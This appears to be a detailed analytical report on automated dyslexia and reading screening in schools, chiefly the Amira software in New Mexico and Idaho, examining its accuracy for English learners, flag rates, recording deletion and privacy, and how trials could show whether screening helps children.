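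The norms also changed with the test, so the 20th percentile may not be the same standard in both years. The drop among other pupils suggests that the new standard was lower for everyone. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a change that took other pupils from 29 to 24 percent would take English learners from 54 to about 48. The remaining eight points of the English learners' drop may be because Amira is fairer to them than the keyboard test was, or because they learned more that year.

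Another possibility is that different children took the test. The number tested fell by 26 percent, from 79,851 to 59,075, perhaps because the state didn't require Amira after second grade. At the extreme, if 26 percent of English learners had dropped out of the data and all of them had scored below the 20th percentile, the share of English learners below that mark would have fallen from 54 to 38 percent without any change in the test or the children's reading. The real effect was probably much smaller, but the company's paper doesn't account for it.

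Arizona offers a simpler example of results that changed because of the test. In Tucson's main school district, the share of tested children rated proficient in English rose from 10 percent in 2025 to 24 percent in 2026 after the state lowered the passing score, according to ProPublica's *Arizona Lowered the Bar for Its English Fluency Test*.

### Did the gap narrow by 36 percent?

The company's headline figure is a 36 percent narrowing of the proficiency gap. English learners had been reaching proficiency at 0.45 times the rate of other pupils, and under Amira the ratio was 0.61. The 36 percent is the increase in that ratio. Other ways of measuring the gap give different answers:

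| Measure | All grades, before | All grades, after | Kindergarten, before | Kindergarten, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learners proficient | 14.7% | 24.6% | 10.4% | 16.7% |
| Others proficient | 32.7% | 40.1% | 31.4% | 40.3% |
| Ratio of the two | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Gap in percentage points | 18.0 | 15.5 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| Ratio of shares *not* proficient | 1.27 | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.40 |

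The overall gap in percentage points narrowed by 14 percent, but the relative gap barely changed. English learners were 27 percent more likely than other pupils to fall short of proficiency before the change and 26 percent more likely afterwards.

In kindergarten, the gap widened by 2.6 percentage points, although the company says it narrowed in every grade. Both statements are correct because the company compares the groups using a ratio, which tends to rise when both groups start from low percentages and gain several points. But the kindergarten result depends on the choice of measure, and kindergarten is one of the two grades the company chose as the hardest test of its software.

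The first-grade results support the company's case better, because the gap fell from 18.4 to 14.6 points. The paper calls this the largest improvement of any grade, but fourth and fifth grade improved more by the company's own ratio.

The paper's conclusions are also inconsistent. It describes the hypothesis of bias as "disproven by 7 separate definitive analyses", but later says that the New Mexico comparison doesn't prove the scoring free of bias and that more detailed checks by task and accent are still under way. The second statement fits the evidence much better. The paper also criticizes a competing test, STAR, for flagging perhaps up to 40 percent of English learners in Massachusetts, the same share that scored below the 20th percentile on Amira in New Mexico.

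### Does testing in the first language help?

A test in a child's first language can help distinguish a reading difficulty from limited English. Amira has a Spanish version, written for Spanish instead of translated from English, and its maker says that comparing a child's English and Spanish results reliably makes this distinction. The May paper gives no accuracy figures for that claim.

The best independent evidence is from Goodrich and colleagues, who tested 220 Spanish-English bilingual children in both languages in kindergarten and again about a year later, in first grade. They counted a child as at risk only if she read poorly in her better language, so a child who read poorly in English but well in Spanish was not counted.

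| | English-only classes | Classes in both languages |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 97 | 123 |
| At risk in first grade | 23 | 22 |
| Best single kindergarten test | English vocabulary | Rapid naming of letters in English |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 96% |
| Specificity | 55% | 76% |
| Share of flags that were right | About 39% | About 47% |

The last row follows from the other figures. In English-only classes, the test flagged 45 percent of the children who were not at risk, and about 61 percent of all flags were false. The paper incorrectly describes 45 percent of the flags as false.

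For children in English-only classes, the Spanish tests of letter naming and word sounds predicted reading no better than chance. Most had barely begun to learn letters in Spanish, so a low score was not very informative. Those with larger Spanish vocabularies were more likely to be at risk, perhaps because they had heard less English. In classes taught in both languages, the Spanish tests worked much better, and all four together had a sensitivity of 91 percent and a specificity of 82 percent.

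A good score on a Spanish reading test is reassuring for any child, but a poor score means much less if the child hasn't been taught to read in Spanish. The study can't show that teaching in both languages caused the better predictions, because the children taught that way were all in Texas, most of the others were in South Carolina, and the two groups had different cut-offs for being at risk.

Suitable tests are also hard to find. Najarro (2026), in *Why Standardized Tests in English Fall Short for English Learners*, reports that 35 states and the District of Columbia offered some state tests in other languages in 2025, up from 31 states in 2020. These are general academic tests, not dyslexia screeners. Cost is one obstacle to offering them. Another is that most English learners are taught in English, so a test in English better matches what they have learned.

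Even when tests exist, their norms are a problem for bilingual children. In the English-only classes, 42 percent of the children scored more than one standard deviation below average in their better language, compared with the 16 percent expected from norms based mainly on children who speak one language. Amira Learning has produced separate norms from more than 52,000 Spanish-English bilingual students. Goodrich and colleagues suggest comparing each child more narrowly, with others at the same level of English in similar classes.

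Bilingual norms can show that a child is doing as well as her bilingual peers, but not that she is doing well enough, because those peers may need help too. A school could use the bilingual norms when it considers a disability and the general norms when it plans reading lessons.

Full evaluations are also less certain for bilingual children. In *Development and item selection of the language and dyslexia screening questionnaire*, clinicians used structured judgment and discussion to decide which bilingual children were at risk of dyslexia, because no fully normed bilingual tests of the relevant skills were available. Studies of a tool's accuracy for these children have to rely on the same kind of judgment.

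### People misjudge these children too

Goodrich and colleagues describe research showing that American schools identify too few bilingual children as having learning disabilities from kindergarten to second grade and too many after third grade. They link the two patterns, because children who don't get help early fall further behind. A teacher may reasonably assume that a six-year-old reads slowly because she is still learning English, and decide to wait. By the time the child is nine, the accumulated effects of poor support can look like a disability.

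Underidentification also affects children who speak only English. In the New Orleans study, a questionnaire flagged about half the pupils at two mostly Black schools, in a state that already required dyslexia screening before third grade. Bennett Shaywitz, one of the researchers, told Sparks that schools "don't want to identify kids as having a problem", but this is his interpretation and the study did not measure it.

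Dialect can lead people to underestimate a child's language ability. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which children who spoke minority dialects were more likely to get unfairly low language ratings or be misdiagnosed with language impairment. Even specialists who transcribe speech sound by sound can hear what they expect rather than what was said.

A teacher who checks the software's marks but doesn't know African American English may hear "col", agree that the child misread "cold", and leave a false error in place. The same bias can affect accuracy studies, since researchers usually treat the human score as correct. Amira Learning reports that teachers who re-score its tests correct English learners' results about as often as other children's. The rates could be similar because the software is equally accurate for both groups, or because teachers missed some of its errors on English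 learners' speech. A better check would have people who know the children's dialect or first language score a sample of recordings without seeing the software's marks.

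## What has happened in schools that adopted automated screening?

Automated screening has given schools quick results for whole grades, but some schools have had trouble with equipment, parents' objections and storing recordings of children's voices. It is still unclear whether flagged children get better help than before. Much of the public record comes from New Mexico, which made the Amira screener compulsory for its youngest pupils in 2025 and let districts opt out a year later.

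### New Mexico's first year

New Mexico's schools had been using a test from Istation, a company that merged with Amira Learning in June 2024. The state required the companies' combined product in kindergarten through second grade starting in the 2025–26 school year. Ortiz (2026) reports in *AI in K-12 Education*, a brief for the legislature's education committee, that children take it three times a year and those who aren't yet proficient take it monthly. According to Amira Learning's *New Mexico Amira ISIP Assess User Manual SY2526*, the state also requires dyslexia screening for every first grader and has approved Amira for it.

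Ortiz couldn't find out how the education department had vetted the software or whom it had consulted. The state had no purchasing standards for AI tools in schools and apparently no formal way to judge whether a tool like Amira was achieving its purpose. The department had built its data systems for its own operations, so they were poorly suited to outside evaluation.

Some teachers also told the Albuquerque Journal that Amira's scores didn't match what their pupils could do, especially pupils with a foreign accent or a speech disorder, according to Government Technology's *New Mexico Education Committee Recommends AI Oversight Body*. These accounts are anecdotal, and teachers misjudge children too, but they are consistent with the research on speech disorders.

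New Mexico pays Amira Learning $2.7 million a year, including $1.4 million for the statewide test, according to KUNM's *THURS* (2026), a public radio news roundup. The test alone costs about $24 for each of the 59,075 children who took it at mid-year. Testing each child in person for ten minutes, three times a year, would cost $20 if the tester earns $40 an hour. On these rough numbers, the software may not save money, so the case for it is that it saves teachers' time.

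### From 45 percent to 17 percent

On July 15, 2026, Amira's chief executive, Mark Angel, and Lynn Vasquez of the education department appeared before New Mexico lawmakers for an agenda item titled "Update on Assessments and Amira". Casap, a former Google executive, later publicized the department's figures in an opinion column, *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, writing that Amira had flagged 16.7 percent of first graders for signs of dyslexia, while the previous screener had flagged 45 percent.

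The old rate was too high for dyslexia. Even if 20 percent of children have it, the top of the usual range, at least 25 of every 45 flags were false. If 10 percent have it, at least 35 were false. Casap writes that nearly half the state's six-year-olds were wrongly labeled, but that would be true only if every flag had been wrong.

If the two figures cover similar children, Amira must also have produced fewer false alarms than the old test. Among 1,000 first graders, 100 of whom have dyslexia, the old test would have flagged at least 350 children who don't have it. Amira would have flagged only 167 children in total, rightly or wrongly.

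The flag rate doesn't show how many children with dyslexia Amira misses. All three rows below are consistent with 167 flags:

| Share of children with dyslexia whom Amira flags | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 87 | 20 |
| 50% | 50 | 117 | 50 |
| 16.7%, the same as flagging at random | 17 | 150 | 83 |

If the old test caught 90 of the 100 children, the number missed has risen from 10 to 50 in the second row.

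Casap describes the new rate as in line with national estimates, which is weak evidence that the tool is accurate. If 20 percent of children have dyslexia, a tool that flags 16.7 percent misses about a sixth of them or more. If 7.1 percent have it, more than half of the flags are false.

Many of the children the old test wrongly flagged for dyslexia probably did need help with reading. In Albuquerque, the state's largest district, only 34 percent of first graders were proficient readers in May 2026, according to Robbins. If a school gave extra lessons to every child flagged for dyslexia, the lower flag rate could have left some weak readers without those lessons, unless the school also acted on Amira's general reading score.

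Albuquerque's leaders consider the year a success because first- and second-grade results were the highest since at least 2021. But the state changed its test that year, and the new standard was probably easier for everyone. Children also practiced with Amira's tutoring program, so they may have become better at speaking to the software as well as at reading.

Casap compares opposition to Amira with the rejection of vaccines, and says both set fear against settled science. The research he cites supports explicit teaching of phonics, the links between letters and sounds. A school can accept that research and still doubt whether a particular speech recognizer flags the right children.

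### Districts and parents opt out

The Santa Fe district paused its use of Amira on July 30, and Los Alamos followed within days. Both were responding to parents who wanted to know where the company kept their children's recordings and how it used them. Jennifer Guy, the Los Alamos superintendent, also raised concerns about accuracy. Robbins reports that Los Alamos planned to use DIBELS, which a teacher gives in person, and that Santa Fe's fallback was i-Ready, a computer test that doesn't record voices.

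According to Jones, a local reporter, the education department told districts on August 4 that they could use paper tests or apply for a waiver to use a different assessment. Romero (2026) reports in *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools* that 18 of the state's 189 districts and charter schools had opted for an alternative by September 1.

Albuquerque kept the software. The district had already gone beyond the state's requirement by having third graders and four-year-olds use Amira every week. At a board meeting on August 19, parents and other campaigners presented nearly 800 signatures calling for an immediate halt. One of their complaints was that the district's opt-out form didn't mention AI. The district now lets parents choose a paper-and-pencil test. Parents in Georgia also objected, and a paper version was being prepared there, according to the Atlanta television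 station 11Alive.

A paper version of the screener resolves the privacy complaint, but someone still has to listen to the child read aloud, so some of the work returns to the teacher. The paper version may also flag different children. Unless the publisher has shown that both versions give the same child about the same score, two classmates with equal skills could get different results because one family opted out.

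In late August, 35 state lawmakers from both parties asked the education department to require parental consent before schools collect any data from pupils. Federal special-education law doesn't require consent for screening, so the requirement would be a new protection. It would also leave some children unscreened. In the New Orleans study, parents of 76 percent of the flagged children agreed to further testing. If the same share of parents consented to screening, a tool with 80 percent sensitivity would find about 61 of every 100 children with dyslexia instead of 80.

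An opt-out would probably miss fewer children, because those whose parents never return the form would still take the test. Parents have a real choice only if the form mentions the AI and the recording. At least one Albuquerque mother who objected to Amira told Robbins that she wanted her child assessed, so a clear form with a good alternative might satisfy many critics.

### Deleting recordings limits human review

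Under the original terms, Amira Learning stored children's recordings without their names for the length of the state contract, though a district could ask for deletion. Someone who knows a child may still recognize her voice in an unnamed recording.

After the protests, the department let districts delete recordings daily, weekly or at the end of the year, or not save them at all. Albuquerque chose to delete test recordings within 48 hours and to stop recording tutoring sessions, although the software still listens to and scores them. The company also certified that it had deleted the district's recordings from earlier years. Las Cruces received written confirmation of a similar deletion (Willis, 2026, *LCPS says Amira recordings deleted as district questions assessment’s future*), but its school board later questioned the test's reliability.

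Angel told the Albuquerque Journal that the company stores recordings so teachers can listen to them, and that it would stop immediately if the state asked. Teachers do need the recordings to check the scoring, so deleting them sooner also limits human review.

| When the district deletes recordings | What people can still check |
|---|---|
| End of the school year | A teacher can listen at any time that year, and so can a psychologist if the child is referred |
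| Weekly | A teacher can listen if she does it within days |
| Within 48 hours | A teacher can listen if she does it almost at once |
| Never saved | Nobody can check how the software scored the child's speech |

A 48-hour limit on keeping recordings can work if the school plans for it. Listening to four flagged children's passages takes 6 to 16 minutes, so a teacher who tests her class on Monday could listen on Tuesday. If she tests on Friday, the recordings are gone before she returns to school. The limit also seems to conflict with the company's procedure, which gives its staff three business days to check recordings that the software couldn't score.

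Districts could keep recordings of flagged children and recordings with sound problems until the school has decided what to do next, and delete the rest quickly. At New Mexico's flag rate, they could delete about five recordings in six immediately if few had sound problems. But nobody could later find out why the software had cleared a child who turned out to have dyslexia.

According to the Journal's report, which KUNM carried, Amira uses pupils' voices to train its software. That is hard to reconcile with Angel's statement that the recordings are for teachers and serve no internal purpose. If the company has already trained a model on a recording, deleting the recording doesn't remove its effect on the model. Angel denies that the company sells recordings or passes them to anyone else.

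The state has since proposed a rule on student data that would allow some AI training and would not apply to existing contracts (Willis, *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training*, November 2, 2026). It may therefore do little about the contract that started the argument. The department also maintains that Amira's recordings aren't biometric voiceprints, which are sets of measurements that identify a speaker. A recording isn't itself a voiceprint, but anyone with a clear recording can make a voiceprint from it.

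### Does the software change over time?

The lawmakers also warned of "model drift" in their letter. They feared that training on children's voices would change how the software behaves, and that nobody was checking whether it remained accurate. Willis (2026) reports in *Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers* that the company disputed this. Angel called the concern "a complete misunderstanding", saying that the test doesn't change between the beginning and end of a school year.

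If so, a teacher can compare a child's September and May scores without worrying that a software update affected them. But the reply doesn't cover changes from one year to the next, which matter to a state that wants to know whether its first graders are improving. Even an unchanged model can become less accurate when schools change their microphones or enroll children who speak differently from those in the training data.

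Angel also argued that more than 30 state agencies have approved Amira and that none would rely on its data if the lawmakers were right. These approvals are weak evidence because state reviewers work largely from what companies submit.

It would be better to keep a fixed set of recordings, with parents' permission, and run every new version of the software on it. If a new version gave the same recordings noticeably different scores, the state would know before comparing results from different years. A district that deletes all its recordings can't run this check on its own children's speech.

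### Idaho's iPads

Idaho's first year with Amira shows how much results can depend on equipment. Amira replaced the state's multiple-choice reading test in October 2025. In Boundary County, only 11 percent of kindergartners scored at or above grade level, the lowest share in the state. Epperly (2026) reports in *Schools continue to work out kinks in new statewide reading test* that the district partly blamed the protective cases on its iPads, which kept the software from capturing children's voices properly. Scores rose after the district switched to touchscreen Chromebooks, though the children's reading may also have improved in the meantime.

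In Gooding, another Idaho district, children accidentally closed the test's browser tab or rotated the screen. The elementary school's principal said the biggest problem was getting the youngest children to speak loudly and clearly enough for the software to register them. A shy child who reads well could therefore get a low score.

State trainers had told the principal that she could test a whole class at once if the children sat far apart. Her school found it better to test four to six at a time while the others did something quiet. A class of 25 makes five to seven groups, and each group takes 20 to 25 minutes, so testing the class takes between one hour 40 minutes and almost three hours. Giving each child a ten-minute test in person would take over four hours, so the software still saves time, but much less than testing the whole class at once would.

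Idaho's education department is confident that the scores are accurate for most students, because the statewide results resemble those of earlier years. But a statewide average can look normal even when one small county's results are badly wrong. Boundary County's problem was easy to spot because 11 percent was so low. If the cases had affected only three children in each class, the totals might have looked ordinary, and those children's poor scores might have been accepted as accurate.

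Districts should compare results by school, grade and type of device before anyone acts on individual flags, because teachers looking at one child at a time would have trouble seeing a pattern across a group. If the children who used one type of device did unusually badly, that is a reason to retest all of them.

### When nobody acts on the flag

A flag helps a child only if someone acts on it. In a Boston University survey of educators in 39 states, nearly half reported having no systematic procedures, and schools often screened mainly to comply with requirements.

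If a school's goal in screening is compliance, human review may be only nominal. A teacher may have permission to overrule the software but no time to open the report and no instructions for using it. The school's work is finished when the last child has taken the test, so a correct flag has no more effect than a wrong one.

Suppose a screening tool flags all 100 children with dyslexia in a district, but only half of them attend schools with follow-up procedures. If 90 percent of flagged children get extra teaching in those schools and 30 percent do in the others, 60 children get help. If every school had these procedures, 72 children would get help even if the tool flagged only 80. These percentages are invented, but they show why a district might gain more from fixing its procedures than from buying a more accurate screener.

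New Mexico has begun to require some of these procedures. Under a law the governor signed in March 2026, a school that identifies a reading difficulty from a literacy test must write to the parents within 30 days. It must also send them monthly progress reports and a plan for reading at home that addresses the child's weak skills (Heubeck, 2026, *Why This Under-the-Radar Piece of Literacy Reform*).

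Parents may badly need the information. Amanda Aragon Bernabe, who runs an education advocacy group in the state, told Heubeck that 88 percent of surveyed parents of fourth graders thought their children read at or above grade level, while only 20 percent of fourth graders scored "proficient" on a national test. The real gap is probably smaller, since "proficient" on that test is a higher standard than reading at grade level, but it still seems large. Bernabe also observes that states that test children and notify parents get strong results. Those states often changed how they teach reading as well, so it is hard to attribute the results to the letters.

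The extra work depends on what counts as a reading difficulty. At the state's current rate, about four children in a first-grade class of 25 would be flagged for dyslexia, and their reports would take an hour a month at 15 minutes each. If a school in Albuquerque counted every first grader who wasn't proficient, a class would have 16 or 17 such children, and the reports would take more than four hours a month. Teachers with that many to write are likely to send home standard text.

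The 30-day deadline is also a problem when schools delete recordings quickly. In Albuquerque, the recording may be deleted four weeks before the parents get the letter. If they think the software misrecognized their child's speech, the school can retest the child, but nobody can check the original recording.

Procedures matter even more where a school can't refer children to anyone. In the Philippines, where specialists are scarce, the education department's Project SABAY is a 15-minute screening that children take with a teacher's help. The teacher can notice a broken microphone or a frightened child, the kinds of problems that spoiled scores in Idaho. But if she has to sit with one child at a time, a class of 40 takes ten hours. Most of the children it flags may also wait a long time for a full evaluation, so the benefit would depend largely on how much their teacher can help them in class.

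## How can one tell whether a screening system helps children?

The most direct way is to randomly assign some schools to use the system, then compare children's reading in schools with and without it. No published trial appears to have done this for dyslexia screening. The closest evidence comes from trials of language screening, regular testing, reading lessons and ADHD assessment, and from a Wisconsin system that predicted which pupils would not finish high school on time.

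An accurate flag helps a child only if someone responds to it, the child gets extra teaching (perhaps after a full evaluation) that she wouldn't otherwise have had, and the teaching works.

Suppose extra lessons raise a child's reading by 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move her from the 10th percentile to about the 16th. With the screener, 80 percent of flagged children get the lessons, but 30 percent would have got them without it. The screener therefore raises flagged children's reading by an average of (0.80 − 0.30) × 0.3, or 0.15 standard deviations. If it flags 26 percent of pupils, the average for the whole school rises by only 0.04 standard deviations, too little to notice in the school's published results.

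### Wisconsin's dropout flags

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department estimated every middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time and sorted pupils into low-, moderate- and high-risk groups. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the system ranked pupils well. Nearly 97 percent of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70 percent of the high-risk group.

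It is much less clear that the flags helped anyone. The study used regression discontinuity, which compares children just above a cut score with children just below it. The two groups are nearly alike except for their label, so a jump in outcomes at the cut score is probably an effect of the label. A high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of almost 12, so the flags may have done a lot of good or none. The study covered about 215,000 pupils, but only 1,888 were close enough to the cut score between moderate and high risk to be compared.

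The department advised schools to start with the high-risk group. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department never prescribed what schools should do about a score, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. So even a clear finding of no benefit wouldn't have shown whether schools ignored the flags or gave help that didn't work.

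Perdomo and colleagues also doubt that the state needed to flag individual pupils. Data on schools and districts predicted dropout almost as well as data on each pupil, so sending help to the worst-off schools would have worked about as well. That argument is weaker for dyslexia, which affects some children in every school.

Any district whose tool has a cut score could run the same kind of analysis, but it would have to use the software's original scores. If teachers re-mark or retest children near the cut score, those who end up just above it are no longer similar to those just below it.

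### Four kinds of study

| Study | What happens to the flags | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in a new population | Researchers compare them with full evaluations | How many flags and all-clears are right | Whether anyone would act on them |
| Silent running | The tool runs beside normal practice, and staff don't see the results | Whether it works on the school's own equipment, and where it disagrees with teachers | How staff would respond |
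| Early live use | Staff use the flags while researchers observe | Who opens the reports, what they misread and how long it takes | Whether children read better |
| Randomized trial by school | Some schools get the flags and others don't | Whether reading improves | Why, unless researchers record each step in the chain |

This order makes sense because a broken microphone or a badly placed cut score does less damage if it is discovered in 3 schools rather than 200.

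Medical researchers have checklists for reporting such studies, and developers of reading screeners could use them too. STARD-AI is for studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition. TRIPOD+AI is for studies that build or test a prediction model, whether or not it uses machine learning. DECIDE-AI is for small, early studies of AI decision support in live clinical use, and it covers how people worked with the system. These checklists make a study's weaknesses easier to see, though they can't fix a poor design. Ahmed asks for fuller and more standardized reporting in research on learning disabilities, where many studies report little beyond accuracy.

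### Missed children nobody evaluates

Studying a screening system's accuracy in a new population avoids many of the flaws of laboratory studies, but the results can be badly misleading if researchers fully evaluate only the flagged children. This error, called verification bias, is tempting because full evaluations are expensive and flagged children seem the obvious ones to evaluate.

In the worked example of 1,000 children, the tool flags 260, of whom 80 have dyslexia, and clears 740, of whom 20 have it. If researchers evaluate only the 260 flagged children, they find the 80 with dyslexia but not the other 20, so the tool seems to have caught every case.

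Evaluating a random fifth of the unflagged children corrects this:

| | Only flagged children evaluated | Random fifth of the others evaluated too |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged children evaluated | 260 | 260 |
| Unflagged children evaluated | 0 | 148 |
| Dyslexia found among flagged children | 80 | 80 |
| Dyslexia found among unflagged children | 0 | 4 |
| Estimated number of missed children | 0 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
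| Estimated sensitivity | 80/80 = 100% | 80/100 = 80% |

Each unflagged child in the sample stands for five, so the four cases represent about 20. Because this estimate depends on only four cases among 148 children, the true number missed could plausibly be from about 5 to 50, which puts sensitivity between 61 and 94 percent. Researchers can narrow the range by sampling more heavily among children who scored just above the cut score, where most misses are likely to be, and giving each of those children less weight in the total.

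The sample of unflagged children has to be random. If a school evaluates only those who worry their teachers, it will find some missed cases, but it can't use them to estimate how many were missed across the whole school, because those children aren't typical of the unflagged group.

Such designs are feasible on a large scale. *Standardizing test scores for a target population* describes a study of language impairment in Surrey, England, that collected screening data on 7,267 children. The researchers excluded children in special schools and those learning English as an additional language, then selected 636 of the remaining 6,459, about one in ten, for individual assessment.

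### Running the tool silently

Once a school acts on the tool's flags, it is harder to tell whether they were right. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 children would end the year as weak readers without help. The tool flags 80 of them, and extra lessons bring 20 of those up to standard. If the reference standard is the reading test in May, those 20 count as false alarms. Sensitivity seems to fall from 80 to 75 percent, and the share of flags that are right from 31 to 23 percent. Both figures would fall further if the lessons helped more of the flagged children.

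Silent running avoids the problem because nobody has acted on the results yet. It also lets a district find out how many sessions fail and which children the tool and their teachers disagree about.

Withholding the software's flags during a study could delay help for a child who needs it. A district can limit this harm by keeping its existing screening in place and releasing the flags as soon as the evaluations are done. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results, but any examination above a set risk score still went to a joint discussion. A school could likewise send only the strongest flags to a reading specialist, without showing them to teachers.

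### Faster decisions in ADHD clinics

A trial in England used the same idea to test how a report affects clinicians. QbTest is a 20-minute computer test of attention and impulse control, with a camera that tracks how much the child moves. Hollis, Hall and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of a computerised test of attention and activity (QbTest)*, analyzed data from 250 children and teenagers referred for a first ADHD assessment. All of them took the test, and they were randomly assigned to have their clinician get the report either immediately or only after the study ended.

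| | Report shown (123) | Report withheld (127) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision about ADHD within six months | 76% | 60% |
| ADHD ruled out | 20% | 9% |
| Median consultation time to a decision | 150 minutes | 165 minutes |
| Median days to a decision | 96 | 108 |
| Sensitivity of clinicians' diagnoses | 86.0% | 96.1% |
| Specificity of clinicians' diagnoses | 39.5% | 36.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 50 percent for the second figure in the first row, but its results list 76 decisions among 127 children, which is 60 percent.

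The report clearly helped clinicians reach a decision, and those who had it were more confident in their diagnoses. The differences in days and in accuracy could be due to chance. The accuracy figures are also uncertain because they leave out children who were still waiting for a decision, and because about half of the reference diagnoses lacked information from either a parent or a teacher.

A faster decision of the same quality benefits a family that has waited months. The trial provides little evidence about what happened to the children afterwards, and 153 participants did not complete its quality-of-life questionnaire. The report saved about £2.40 of staff time per child, while the test cost £20 to £22. Hollis and colleagues left out that price because both groups took the test, but a clinic new to QbTest would probably have spent more in the first six months.

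Later studies looked at the test in ordinary use. *A national evaluation of QbTest to support ADHD assessment*, for example, combined figures with qualitative evidence. The review *QbTest for ADHD assessment and medication management* reports that staff found the test sped up diagnosis but wanted to settle where it belonged in the process. Families liked the shorter wait but didn't want children labelled in a hurry. One service saved appointments by replacing some classroom observations with the test.

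A trial can miss that last change. Hollis and colleagues added QbTest to the usual assessment, so their results don't show what happens when a clinic uses it to replace part of that assessment. In a school, an observer might find that teachers had stopped listening to children read because the software does it, and accuracy figures would not show that loss.

### How big would a school trial have to be?

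A trial of a reading screener should randomize whole schools, not individual children. A teacher who sees flags for half her class may start to look differently at the other half, and the two halves share the same reading groups. But pupils in one school tend to resemble each other, so each additional child from the same school adds less information. The trial has to be larger by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

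where *m* is the number of children measured per school and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. If ρ is 0.15 and each school has 25 flagged children, the factor is 4.6.

A trial that randomized individual children would need about 1,400 of them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.15 standard deviations. Randomizing whole schools instead would require about 6,400 flagged children in more than 250 schools. Adjusting for the children's earlier reading scores would reduce the number needed, perhaps by a lot.

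Researchers also have to compare the same kind of child in the schools that use the tool and in the comparison schools. The simplest way is to run the tool in the comparison schools too but withhold the results, as Hollis and colleagues did with QbTest, so that both groups include flagged children. Otherwise researchers would have to compare whole schools, and the effect on flagged children would almost disappear in the school average.

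Researchers must also decide what the comparison schools should do. Comparing software with no screening would test whether screening helps. Most American states already require screening, so a more practical trial would compare software with a test that a teacher gives. The difference would probably be smaller, and researchers might reasonably aim to show that the software is no worse and saves time.

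A Swedish breast-screening trial took that approach, randomly assigning 105,934 women to two groups (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, *The Lancet*, January 2026). In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read the mammogram.

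The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors found before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if its rate was no more than 20 percent higher, and the upper end of the margin of error was 18 percent higher. A serious increase is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't prove that AI prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

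The study included more than 100,000 women, but its main result depended on about 175 interval cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found no sign that AI had lowered the number of cancers detected.

Cancer screening programs count interval cases, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Schools could similarly count the children whom a screener clears in first grade and someone else identifies with dyslexia by third grade. This count would be too low because a child with dyslexia can go through school without a diagnosis, whereas a missed cancer is usually discovered within a few years.

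A state that plans to introduce a screener in all its schools can get much of this evidence cheaply. If it can't equip every school in the first year, it can randomly choose which schools go first and, at the end of that year, compare children's reading in those schools with reading in the schools still waiting.

### Trials of screening and of what follows it

The closest trial of screening itself was done with Dutch toddlers. In *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Screening for Language Delay in Toddlers*, van Agt, van der Stege and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 55 doctors at child health centers either to give a five-minute language screening at about 15 to 18 months and again at 24 months, or to carry on as usual. Toddlers with poor results went on to a specialist assessment, and then treatment if they needed it. The researchers followed the children to age eight.

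| At age eight | Screening | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Poor reading | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Poor spelling | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Poor spoken language | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| In a special school | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| Had repeated a grade | 6.1% | 4.9% |

The paper's evidence is too weak to support its conclusion that screening reduces the need for special education, or its recommendation to consider screening nationwide. The differences in special schooling and spelling were significant only by a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that screening does harm, and there was no difference in reading. The team learned the school type of only 57 percent of the children, and two of the researchers worked for the foundation that created the screening test.

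By age five, 10.8 percent of the children in the screening group had received treatment for language problems, against 8.6 percent of the others. Screening therefore led to treatment for about two extra children in every hundred, too few for even an excellent treatment to change the average much. The drop in special schooling looks surprisingly large given that number, since treatment would have had to keep nearly half of those extra children out of special schools. Earlier treatment for other children may account for some of the drop.

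A trial in Indiana schools tested the effect of giving teachers regular test results, using mCLASS from kindergarten to second grade and Acuity in later grades. WestEd's *The Impact of Indiana’s System of Interim Assessments* reports no significant effect on reading or mathematics across all grades, although results for parts of the sample were mixed. These were general school tests, not dyslexia screeners, but the result is a reason not to assume that more information leads to better teaching.

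In a 2015 federal evaluation, first graders who got extra reading help did worse than similar children who didn't, but that result applies only to children near the cut score. In *Evaluation of Response to Intervention Practices for Elementary School Reading*, Balu, Zhu and colleagues (2015) studied 146 schools in 13 states, all with at least three years' experience of screening children and giving extra help in stages. They used regression discontinuity to compare pupils just below the cut score, most of whom got extra help, with those just above it. They found no significant effect in second or third grade.

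The evaluation therefore doesn't show that extra help harms the weakest readers. But when a school raises the cut score to miss fewer cases, it adds children near the cut score. So a needless flag may do more harm than a few weeks of missed class time, and the case for very sensitive screening depends on that harm being small.

Well-designed language teaching can improve children's reading. In an English trial, an automated app measured young children's spoken language, and researchers then randomly assigned 193 schools either to give the children with the weakest language skills 20 weeks of language teaching or to wait. Two years later, the children who had received the teaching were ahead by 0.16 standard deviations in reading comprehension, which would move an average child from the 50th percentile to the 56th (Hulme, West and colleagues, 2025, *The Nuffield Early Language Intervention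 (NELI) programme is associated with lasting improvements*). More than half of the children had dropped out of the study by then, and some of the researchers are affiliated with the company behind the app. Because schools in both groups used the app, the trial tested the teaching and not the screening.

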